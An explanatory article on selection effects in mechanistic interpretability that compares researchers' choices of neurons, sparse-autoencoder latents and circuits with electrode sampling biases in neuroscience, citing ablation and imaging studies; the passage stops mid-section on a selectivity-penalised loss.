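# Selection effects in which model components interpretability researchers study

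## What does it mean to study a network selectively?

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the rules the network ends up using. Those rules lie in the millions or billions of numerical weights that training adjusts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

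Researchers study a network by breaking it into parts and describing them. A component is any part that a researcher may single out for study, from one neuron to a circuit, which is a set of connected components that the researcher believes carries out a particular behaviour. Large networks contain far more components than anyone has described, so general statements about their inner workings rest on a sample. Some components are legible, meaning that a person, or a model standing in for one, can easily describe them in a short phrase. If researchers study legible components more often than illegible ones, their sample will misrepresent the network.

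Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with electrodes, which pick up some cells more readily than others. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, as the AI company Anthropic notes in *decomposing language models into understandable components*, but descriptions of those neurons are still scarce.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers a layer computes for a given input. A list of 512 numbers can be pictured as a point in 512-dimensional space.

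A neuron is a single entry in such a list, but single entries deserve attention only in some layers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word only for layers whose design sets individual entries apart, usually by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. In other layers, an engineer could scramble the entries with a linear transformation and undo this in the next set of weights, and the model would behave exactly as before, with entirely different entries.

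A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Researchers haven't agreed on a more precise definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but decided against it because a network might represent something nobody understands yet. For example, AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure unknown to chemists. They instead defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. The choice matters for studying selection because if features had to be understandable by definition, researchers couldn't ask what share of them people can understand.

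According to the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some concepts this way from the strong claim that they represent all concepts this way.

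### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

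The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature also looks like weak activation of several others. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom present together.

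Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. The network has to tolerate or filter out that interference.

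*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If that is right, a researcher who looks only at neurons with one clear meaning will tend to find the network's common features and miss its rare ones.

A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts the next token perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to lower the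 loss therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though no directions overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are poor units, researchers need another way to propose components. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied to language models, is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent. A latent is a candidate for a feature and no proof of one. For every activation x the autoencoder goes through the same steps:

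1. It encodes: it multiplies x by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, which gives one number per latent.
2. It sets most of those numbers to zero. The TopK design keeps only the k largest. The JumpReLU design keeps those above a threshold that training sets separately for each latent.
3. It decodes: every latent has a direction in activation space, and the autoencoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its number, together with a constant. The sum is the rebuilt activation x̂.
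4. The training procedure compares x̂ with x and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public release of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, start from this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, and λ is the amount each active latent adds to the loss. If one version of the autoencoder reconstructs an activation with squared error 5 using 20 latents, and another does so with squared error 4 using 40, their losses at λ = 0.1 are 7 and 8, so the sparser version has the lower loss. At λ = 0.01 the losses are 5.2 and 4.4, so the less sparse version does. For most of the autoencoders they released, McDougall and colleagues replaced the λ penalty with one that grows with the square of the gap between the number of active latents and a chosen target.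 Bricken and colleagues used an earlier form of the penalty, which adds up the sizes of the latents' values instead of counting the active latents.

The latents and their directions form a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* range from about 16,000 to about a million. Neither part of the loss measures whether a person can describe a latent or how much the network's output depends on it.

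Researchers often measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). This is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always predicting the mean activation. In an invented example, two autoencoders, A and B, reconstruct four activations of two numbers each, with mean (2, 2).

| Activation | Squared distance from the mean | Rebuilt by A | Squared error of A | Rebuilt by B | Squared error of B |
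|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 8 | (3, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 8 | (0, 3) | 1 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | (4, 3) | 1 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| (0, 0) | 8 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Total | 32 | | 4 | | 4 |

Both autoencoders have an FVU of 4/32, or 0.125. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no improvement on the mean. Some papers, including *Aligned Training* (2026), instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus FVU, or 87.5% here. The two autoencoders have the same FVU even though A is slightly wrong on every input, while B is perfect on three inputs and badly wrong on the fourth. FVU also doesn't measure how the error affects the network's later computation, as McDougall and colleagues caution. Real dictionaries always leave some error, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls dark matter.

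### Selection effects

A selection effect is a distortion in a conclusion that arises because cases with certain traits were more likely to be chosen for study. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* illustrates it with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and concludes that the pond holds no small ones, but the net could not have caught them. The philosopher Bostrom (2005) adds that an instrument can also cause a selection effect by sampling some parts of a population more densely than others, even if it misses none of them.

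Uneven sampling of this kind is the more likely danger in interpretability. In an invented example, a network has 1,000 components, of which 100 are legible. Researchers have a 20% chance of studying each legible component and a 2% chance of studying each of the others. On average, they study 20 legible components and 18 others, so legible components make up about 53% of the studied set but only 10% of the network. A reader who took the studied set as typical would overestimate the legible share more than fivefold.

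More work of the same kind does not help. With both probabilities doubled, researchers study 40 legible components and 36 others, and the share is still 53%. In general, if a fraction p of the population is legible and legible components are r times likelier to be studied, their share of the studied set is

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

If 10% of a network's components are legible (p = 10%) and researchers are 10 times as likely to study a legible component as an illegible one (r = 10), about 53% of the components they study will be legible. They would get the same share by sampling evenly (r = 1) from a network in which 53% of components are legible. Researchers can't tell from the studied set alone which kind of network it came from. They also need a random sample of components or an independent estimate of r.

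Selection also distorts how common a trait appears even when nobody selected for it. Suppose that 80% of the legible components respond to single words, and 20% of the others do. Then 26% of the network's 1,000 components respond to single words, compared with about 52% of the studied set.

One well-studied component is enough to show that components of its kind exist, however the researcher found it, but a claim about the typical component needs a fair sample. Bricken and colleagues present their close studies of a few latents as an existence proof, and argue separately that the typical latent is interpretable.

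### Where selection can enter

Researchers choose a unit of analysis before they choose a particular component to study. A researcher who studies neurons one at a time will not see a feature spread over hundreds of them. Larger units have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text) can also be polysemantic, and that some representations may span several layers.

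The method used to propose components also affects which ones get studied. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find directions that are active on few inputs, so it is poorly suited to finding features that are not directions or that are active most of the time. A probe is a classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in a network's activations, so it can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for and could label examples of.

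A dictionary may offer a million latents, and researchers have to decide which components to inspect. Their own preferences can affect this choice more than any other. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and recommends testing methods on tasks drawn at random or chosen to be difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later review, says that cherry-picked results about a single neuron do not show that anyone understands that neuron.

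Even when researchers choose a component fairly, they usually look at only part of its activity. They commonly collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what those inputs share. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines automated descriptions of latents. In one of its experiments, each description is based on ten passages drawn from the 100 on which the latent was most active. If a latent were active on 100,000 passages, those 100 would be the top 0.1% by activity. A description might fit them well but not fit the rest.

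Circuit researchers also choose a behaviour, because they have to name a task before looking for the components that perform it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) states that researchers most commonly pick a clearly defined behaviour, and that one advantage is that the circuit will be easier to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues call the result "Streetlight Interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

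Publication is the last filter. Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit work as a long cycle of guesses and tests, and say that papers usually present only the final description. The *Primer* retells a story from Francis Bacon about a similar omission. A man in a temple was shown a picture of people who had made vows and escaped shipwreck, and he asked where the painter had put those who had made vows and drowned.

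Modest preferences at several stages compound. If legible components are three times as likely as others to get through one stage, and three times as likely to get through the next, they are nine times as likely to get through both. In the network of 1,000 components, they would then make up exactly half of the components that get through both stages.

### Researchers' choices and built-in bias

Some of this selection comes from researchers' methods rather than their preferences. Eddington's fisherman may have wanted small fish, but his net couldn't catch them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the choice of text corpus determines which latents can receive a score, and the paper notes the small selection bias that results. Analyses that look for the patterns accounting for most of the variance in a set of activations are selective in a similar way. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025),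 in *Representation biases*, point out that many common methods treat variance as a proxy for importance, so even an impartial researcher can easily overlook a signal with little variance.

Selection by the researcher and selection by the method need different remedies. Drawing components at random removes the effect of a researcher's preference for attractive examples, but it does not correct for what the method missed. A random sample of an autoencoder's latents represents the dictionary fairly, but it cannot include anything the autoencoder failed to learn. To detect such omissions, researchers need a standard from outside the method, such as a toy network whose features they built in themselves.

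The two kinds of bias are hard to separate in practice because people also choose the methods. Like many developers of sparse autoencoders, McDougall and colleagues evaluate their dictionaries partly by how well a language model can describe the latents. If developers keep only the designs that score well on such a test, their tools become biased toward legible components, and later users inherit that bias without choosing it.

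## What did neuroscience find it had been missing?

Neurons in the brain signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Until around 2010, neuroscientists mostly recorded spikes with single metal microelectrodes (Levenstein and Okun, 2022, *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*). These recordings produced the textbook account of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on work with David Field, Olshausen estimated that this account left about 85% of V1's function unexplained, partly because electrodes had missed most of the cells.

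### How an electrode finds a cell

An extracellular electrode is a fine wire whose tip sits in the tissue between cells. When a neuron near the tip spikes, the voltage there changes briefly. The experimenter advances the wire slowly until one cell's spikes stand out from the background, then stops and studies that cell. Large cells and cells close to the tip produce larger spikes, so experimenters are more likely to study them.

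Recording with an electrode also favours active cells. An electrode picks up nothing from a cell that stays quiet as the tip goes by. It usually picks up several active cells at once, and the experimenter has to tell their spikes apart by shape, which is called spike sorting. According to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP*, sorting software needs tens of spikes from a cell to recognise them as a group. A cell that fires once every five minutes produces only 12 spikes in an hour.

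Experimenters often show a search stimulus, such as a bar of light, while they move the electrode, and keep the cells that react to it. *More than expected*, a study of the relay between the monkey's eye and its cortex, found different populations of cells with single-channel and multi-channel electrodes, and considers this kind of selection a likely cause. Equipment set to detect only downward swings in voltage may also have missed cells whose spikes go upward.

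*Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* calculates that one recording channel should detect the roughly one hundred neurons within 50 micrometres of it, yet researchers usually identify fewer than ten. The review lists possible reasons, including low firing rates, damage from inserting the electrode, and electrical insulation by the probe's body.

### The other 85%

Olshausen estimated that researchers had missed 5–10% of V1 neurons because of small spikes, 5–10% because the neurons did not respond to stimuli, and 50–60% because of low firing rates. These shares add up to 60–80%, but some cells have more than one of these traits. To allow for the overlap, he gave what he called a generous estimate that researchers had adequately sampled 40%. If the traits were independent, the sampled share would be between about 32% (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.40) and about 45% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50).

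Most of the estimate depends on the 50–60% figure, and nobody had counted those cells. The argument for the figure starts from the large amount of energy that spikes use. Studies of the brain's energy use put the average rate in primate cortex at about one spike per second. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) points out that many published recordings showed higher rates, even when the animal was looking at nothing in particular. Olshausen illustrated how missing the slow cells could raise the recorded average, using an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which slow cells are common and fast ones rare. If the true average is 1 spike per second, the share of cells below a threshold of t spikes per second is 1 − e^(−t), and the cells above it average 1 + t. A threshold of 0.7 excludes half the cells, and one of 0.92 excludes 60%. The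 remaining cells would average 1.7 to 1.9 spikes per second, nearly double the true average.

He then considered how well models predict the cells that researchers did sample. The standard model of a V1 cell takes a weighted sum of the light in part of an image, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and scales the result by the activity of neighbouring cells. On films of natural scenes, models built around such weighted sums explained 30–40% of the variance in the cells' responses. The estimate multiplies the two quantities:

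share accounted for = share of cells sampled × share of their variance explained

This gives between 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 84% to 88% is unaccounted for.

The calculation counts the missed cells as completely unexplained. If the models predicted them as well as they predicted the sampled cells, the unexplained share would be 60–70%. The calculation also gives every cell equal weight and uses variance as a measure of function, though a large share of the variance doesn't necessarily mean a large role.

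Specialists disagreed about the models too. Olshausen wrote one part of the review by Carandini and colleagues, who reached no agreement in their joint conclusions on whether the field understood V1 satisfactorily. It seems nobody had built a model with many of the known nonlinear mechanisms and tested it on complex films. Models that nobody had tried might therefore have explained some of the missing variance.

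Olshausen and Field also criticised how researchers chose their stimuli and theories. Experimenters relied on spots, bars and gratings, which work well for characterising linear systems, but a nonlinear cell's responses to them may not predict its responses to a natural scene. Researchers can't test every possible stimulus, since even a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2^384 versions, more than 10^100. They have to select some, and they often chose stimuli that suited their existing ideas of what a cell should do.

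The same bias could affect what they published. Olshausen argued that an emphasis on "telling a story" encouraged investigators to show where a theory explained the data and not where it failed. In the review he added that editors could push authors to make a tidy picture out of messy results. One example was the traditional division of V1 neurons into simple and complex cells, which some later studies suggested might be an artefact of how researchers looked at the data. He did not estimate the size of this bias, and the 85% does not include it.

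### How silent is the cortex?

Some neuroscientists suggested that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent, Levenstein and Okun report. The name for such cells, dark neurons, alludes to the dark matter that astronomers cannot observe directly. (The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders is reconstruction error, which is a different thing.)

Testing the suggestion required a method that could find neurons without relying on their spikes. In cell-attached recording, the experimenter touches a neuron with the tip of a glass pipette, which forms a seal whether or not the neuron fires. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* used this method in awake rats and found that a sound typically drove only about 5% of the population to a high firing rate. This activity is sparse, but a neuron that does not respond to one sound may respond to another.

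Far fewer cells are completely silent. In a similar set of recordings from the part of the mouse cortex that processes whisker touch, 14 of 106 cells (13%) fired less than once every 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun estimate from these data that about 15% of neurons in mouse sensory cortex are silent by that standard. Another 25% fire at up to 1 spike per second, about 35% at 1 to 10, and 25% at more than 10. They call the dark matter problem "a non-problem". In their view, most of the missing cells just fire slowly, and modern probes already pick up many of their spikes as background activity that software cannot assign to a particular cell.

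These figures also allow a rough check on the 85% estimate. A method that cannot detect cells firing below 1 spike per second would miss about 40% of this mouse population, whereas Olshausen assumed 50–60% for V1. The comparison is loose because the species and brain areas differ, but missing 40% would still be a serious omission.

The share of neurons that are silent varies by brain region and situation. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports 190 cell-attached recordings from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, in rats exploring a maze or an open arena, and 163 of them (86%) came from silent neurons. The experimenters could readily make silent cells fire by injecting current, so the cells were able to spike even though they didn't during exploration. A recording of limited length can't show that a cell is permanently silent.

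Undersampling slow cells does not always change the conclusion. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* cites single-electrode recordings in which about 75% of the cells in the upper layers of primate V1 were sharply tuned to the orientation of a line. Recordings from permanently implanted electrode arrays, which researchers don't steer toward responsive cells, gave a proportion consistent with this. Both methods could have missed entirely silent cells.

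### Electrodes and imaging compared

The Allen Institute for Brain Science surveyed the mouse visual cortex without choosing cells by hand. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains that much of the foundational work on vision had used stimuli optimised for individual neurons. The institute instead used a standard set of stimuli and recorded over 63,000 neurons in six cortical areas with two-photon calcium imaging. The microscope measures light from a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a spiking cell, and it can still detect cells that rarely spike.

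Technology Networks reported the result to a wider audience in *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*. The headline seems to rest on a classification of neurons by their responses to drifting gratings, static gratings, natural scenes and natural films. About 10% of the neurons responded reliably to all four, and the largest class responded reliably to none, according to Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*. If the headline is based on this classification, it is too strong, because the nine in ten would include any neuron that responded reliably to only three of the four.

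Siegle and colleagues, at the same institute, tested how much such results depend on the instrument. They compared 41,578 neurons imaged in 170 mice with 11,030 neurons recorded in 52 mice using Neuropixels, thin silicon probes carrying many electrodes. Both sets contained only likely excitatory neurons from the same five visual areas, and the mice saw the same stimuli on closely matched equipment. A neuron counted as responsive if it reacted significantly on at least 25% of the trials with its preferred stimulus.

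Electrode recordings and imaging largely agreed on which stimuli neurons preferred. The recordings showed a larger share of responsive neurons for every kind of stimulus, while imaging showed sharper selectivity, meaning that neurons' responses differed more between kinds of stimulus. Differences in cortical layer, in how much the mice ran and in their genetic modifications explained almost none of the disagreement.

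The gap in responsiveness between electrode recordings and imaging came mainly from the electrodes. Their yield implied a density of about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, while anatomists estimate about 90,000 for excitatory cells alone. To match the electrode results, Siegle and colleagues had to discard the least active 61–93% of imaged neurons, depending on the area. Spike sorting made the problem worse, because it can assign a responsive neuron's spikes to an unresponsive neighbour.

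The gap in selectivity came largely from imaging. A burst of spikes produces a disproportionately large calcium signal, while isolated spikes often disappear in the noise. Siegle and colleagues measured selectivity with lifetime sparseness, which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all stimuli and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The usual formula, for n stimuli with average responses r, is

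S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

Suppose a neuron fires 4, 1, 1 and 1 spikes in response to four stimuli. S is then about 0.47. An instrument that recorded the squares of those numbers (16, 1, 1 and 1) would give an S of about 0.87 for the same spikes. When Siegle and colleagues converted their electrode data into simulated calcium signals, the average distance between the two distributions of selectivity fell from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Some of the difference remained unexplained.

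The Allen Institute's classification of neurons also changed with the recording instrument. At the original 25% threshold, about 40% of the neurons recorded with electrodes were classed as responding reliably to all four kinds of stimulus, and the rest to at least one. Raising the threshold to 40% for the electrode data made the results look very similar to the original classification. A figure such as "nine out of ten" therefore depends on the instrument and the threshold as well as on the cortex.

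Imaging can also hide selectivity. In *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied a motor area in mice that felt an object with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right to report where it was. In electrode recordings, 31% of neurons (220 of 720) changed their selectivity during a trial, compared with only 3–5% in imaging data. The electrodes might have picked up unusual cells, so Wei and colleagues checked recordings from inside individual neurons, which need no spike sorting, and found that 9 of 35 (26%) changed their selectivity. A model of the calcium signal, which is slower than the spikes that cause it, reproduced the differences between electrode recordings and imaging.

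### Cells without an obvious response

Researchers can also record a cell and then leave it out of the analysis. Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019) say in *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* that this typically happens to neurons with no obvious response. They trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port after one tone but not after six others. Of the 177 neurons they recorded in the auditory cortex and a frontal area, 107 (60%) were non-classically responsive, meaning that their average firing rate neither changed with the tone nor ramped during a trial.

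Insanally and colleagues asked whether the timing of individual spikes carried information that was missing from the averages. They used one set of trials to estimate how often each neuron produced each interval between spikes when the rat heard the target tone and when it heard another tone. On a new trial, their algorithm started with a 50% probability that the tone was the target and updated this with Bayes' rule after every interval. For example, an interval 1.2 times as likely on target trials as on other trials raises the probability to about 55%, and a second such interval raises it to 59%. They did the same for the rat's choice to respond or hold back.

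| Neurons | Total | Informative about the tone | Informative about the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex, classically responsive | 39 | 19 | 21 |
| Auditory cortex, non-classically responsive | 64 | 18 | 21 |
| Frontal area, classically responsive | 31 | 20 | 22 |
| Frontal area, non-classically responsive | 43 | 10 | 11 |

Classically responsive neurons were more likely to be informative, but a researcher who kept only classically responsive neurons would have lost about half of the informative neurons in the auditory cortex and a third in the frontal area. The table also shows that most non-classically responsive neurons gave no significant information about the tone, and most gave none about the choice.

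An animal does not necessarily use the information that an algorithm can extract from its neurons. Insanally and colleagues offer some evidence of a link to behaviour, because their predictions of the rats' mistakes improved as they included more non-classically responsive neurons in a group. *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, a later study of mice, found that learning preferentially recruited such neurons in the auditory cortex. The category is broad, though. *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity* defines it as all the neurons that remain after researchers set aside those with clear average responses. Some of the remaining neurons might respond in the ordinary way to a different sound or in a different task.

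Other neurons are hard to describe because they respond to several aspects of a task at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Insanally and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons have computational advantages that flexible behaviour requires. For example, suppose an animal should act when exactly one of two signals, A and B, is present. A downstream neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs from an A cell and a B cell passes a threshold cannot solve this, because if A alone and B alone each push it over the threshold, both together will too. Adding a third cell that fires only when A and B coincide solves the problem, because the downstream neuron can then compute A + B − 2AB, which is 1 for either signal alone and 0 otherwise. A researcher who studied only cells tuned to a single signal would leave out this third cell.

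### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can record every neuron of an artificial network, however rarely it is active, so the electrode's bias toward active neurons does not apply. They can also repeat an input under identical conditions, so they cannot blame unexplained variance on random variation between trials. To test whether the information in a component affects behaviour, they can remove that component alone and run the same input again. Insanally and colleagues could only silence a whole region with a drug, which impaired the rats' performance but did not isolate the role of any one cell.

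Researchers still have to choose which texts or images to show a network, and no collection covers more than a tiny part of what is possible. A unit that is inactive on one collection may be active on another, much as the quiet cells of the dentate gyrus could fire under other conditions. Researchers also have to set a threshold for what counts as a response, and even with complete recordings they can still favour the units that make a good story.

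The latents of a sparse autoencoder are a processed version of a network's activations, somewhat as calcium signals are a processed version of spikes, so they can introduce their own distortions. One way to check for these is to apply two methods to the same network and see which findings hold under both. Siegle and colleagues made a similar comparison in the mouse cortex, using calcium imaging and spike recordings. The neurons' preferred stimuli were similar with both methods, but the share of responsive neurons and the sharpness of their selectivity differed.

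The 85% calculation is harder to transfer to interpretability because it needs a count of the whole population. Anatomists can estimate how many neurons a cubic millimetre of cortex contains, and engineers know exactly how many neurons an artificial network has. Nobody has counted a network's features, and there may be far more features than neurons because of superposition. Researchers can therefore calculate what share of a network's neurons anyone has described, but for features they can only calculate the share of a list drawn up in advance.

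The neuroscience results also do not show which direction the bias takes in artificial networks or how strong it is, so both have to be measured in the networks themselves. Electrodes are more likely to detect active cells for physical reasons, whereas interpretability researchers may favour components that are easy to interpret, and these need not be the most active, selective or important ones.

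## Were the neurons that researchers highlighted typical or important?

Some of the best-known findings in interpretability concern single neurons. In 2017, Radford and colleagues described a neuron that tracked sentiment (whether a text was positive or negative) in a language model trained to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, name this as one of two findings that influenced many later studies. The other concerned neurons in an image network whose preferred images people could easily recognise.

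A neuron that is easy to describe is a good guide to the whole network only if most of the network's neurons resemble it or the network depends on it heavily. A neuron can be easy to describe without meeting either condition. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that explanations based on single neurons tend to assume both.

### How researchers found object detectors

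In an image network, a unit is usually a filter that the network applies at every position in an image, so each unit produces a whole map of activations. Some units respond to a particular kind of object. Early evidence for such object detectors came from people who judged by eye what the units of a scene-classifying network responded to. *Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the human judges with an automatic procedure, and Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a network that sorts images into 365 kinds of scene. The procedure labels a unit in four steps:

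1. It finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions across a set of images, and marks those positions.
2. A separate vision model marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears in the same images.
3. For every concept, the procedure divides the area marked for both the unit and the concept by the area marked for either.
4. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score.

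Bau and colleagues listed only matches that scored at least 4%. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes with a score of 9%, even though the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar".

A score of 4% can be easy or impossible to reach, depending on how common the concept is. The procedure always marks about 1% of the image area for a unit. If a concept also covers 1%, the unit passes when about 8% of its marked area falls on the concept. If a concept covers only 0.1%, even a perfect detector can't score above 10%, and a concept that covers less than 0.04% can never reach 4%. The procedure therefore favours common concepts, whatever the researcher prefers.

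Even with this threshold, matches were uncommon in some networks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units passed 4% in ResNet, the network that the method's developers had rated most interpretable. Some of the other units may have detected something rare or something that wasn't on the list of concepts. Still, a reader who saw only units like the airplane unit would have misjudged what a typical unit was like.

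### Does a network depend on its selective units?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones that matter most. They removed units one at a time by fixing their activity at zero, a method known as ablation, and measured how much worse the network performed. They compared the damage with an index adapted from neuroscience:

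selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class of images that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in later layers. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, also gave no sign that selective units mattered more. The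 researchers' employer, DeepMind (2018), wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

The index gives a low score to units that carry a little information about every class, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does detect such units. The results were similar. They did not test selectivity for features simpler than a class, such as textures, and cautioned that their findings might not apply to such features.

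Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted these results but argued that overall accuracy hides what a unit does. They took a network trained on 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units did, but reduced accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

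Picking the class whose accuracy fell most, out of 365, for each unit is itself a selection effect. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. Suppose removing a unit did no systematic harm, but randomly turned 6% of the right answers in each class wrong and as many wrong answers right, or about six images each way on average. The change in a class's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the largest of the 365 drops would be around 5 points. Some of the published drops are therefore probably too large. Chance would not explain why removing the bed unit lowered accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels in particular, though Leavitt and Morcos note that the class affected was not always one the unit preferred.

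Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking units on one set of images and measuring the damage on another. They also removed units in groups. The table gives their results for the class "ski resort". The first accuracy is for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50%, and the second is for choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing scores 0.27%.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
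|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose them by how much damage their removal caused and looked at the labels only afterwards, so a preference for legible units can't explain the match. Across all classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by just 3.6 points. Units that mattered to many classes also tended to match a concept more closely than those that mattered to one class or none. In this network, a researcher who picked the most legible units would therefore have picked a disproportionate number of important ones.

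They also found that removing 20 units associated with trees from an image generator took away more than half of the tree area in generated pictures of churches and left other objects intact. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* presents similar experiments on classifiers as weaker evidence, and puts the average loss in performance on a class at about 8%, with 50% in one extreme case.

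### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation can mislead both sides of this argument. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them does little harm, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the job doesn't matter. Ablation also can't show whether the network could have learned to work without such units.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

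loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

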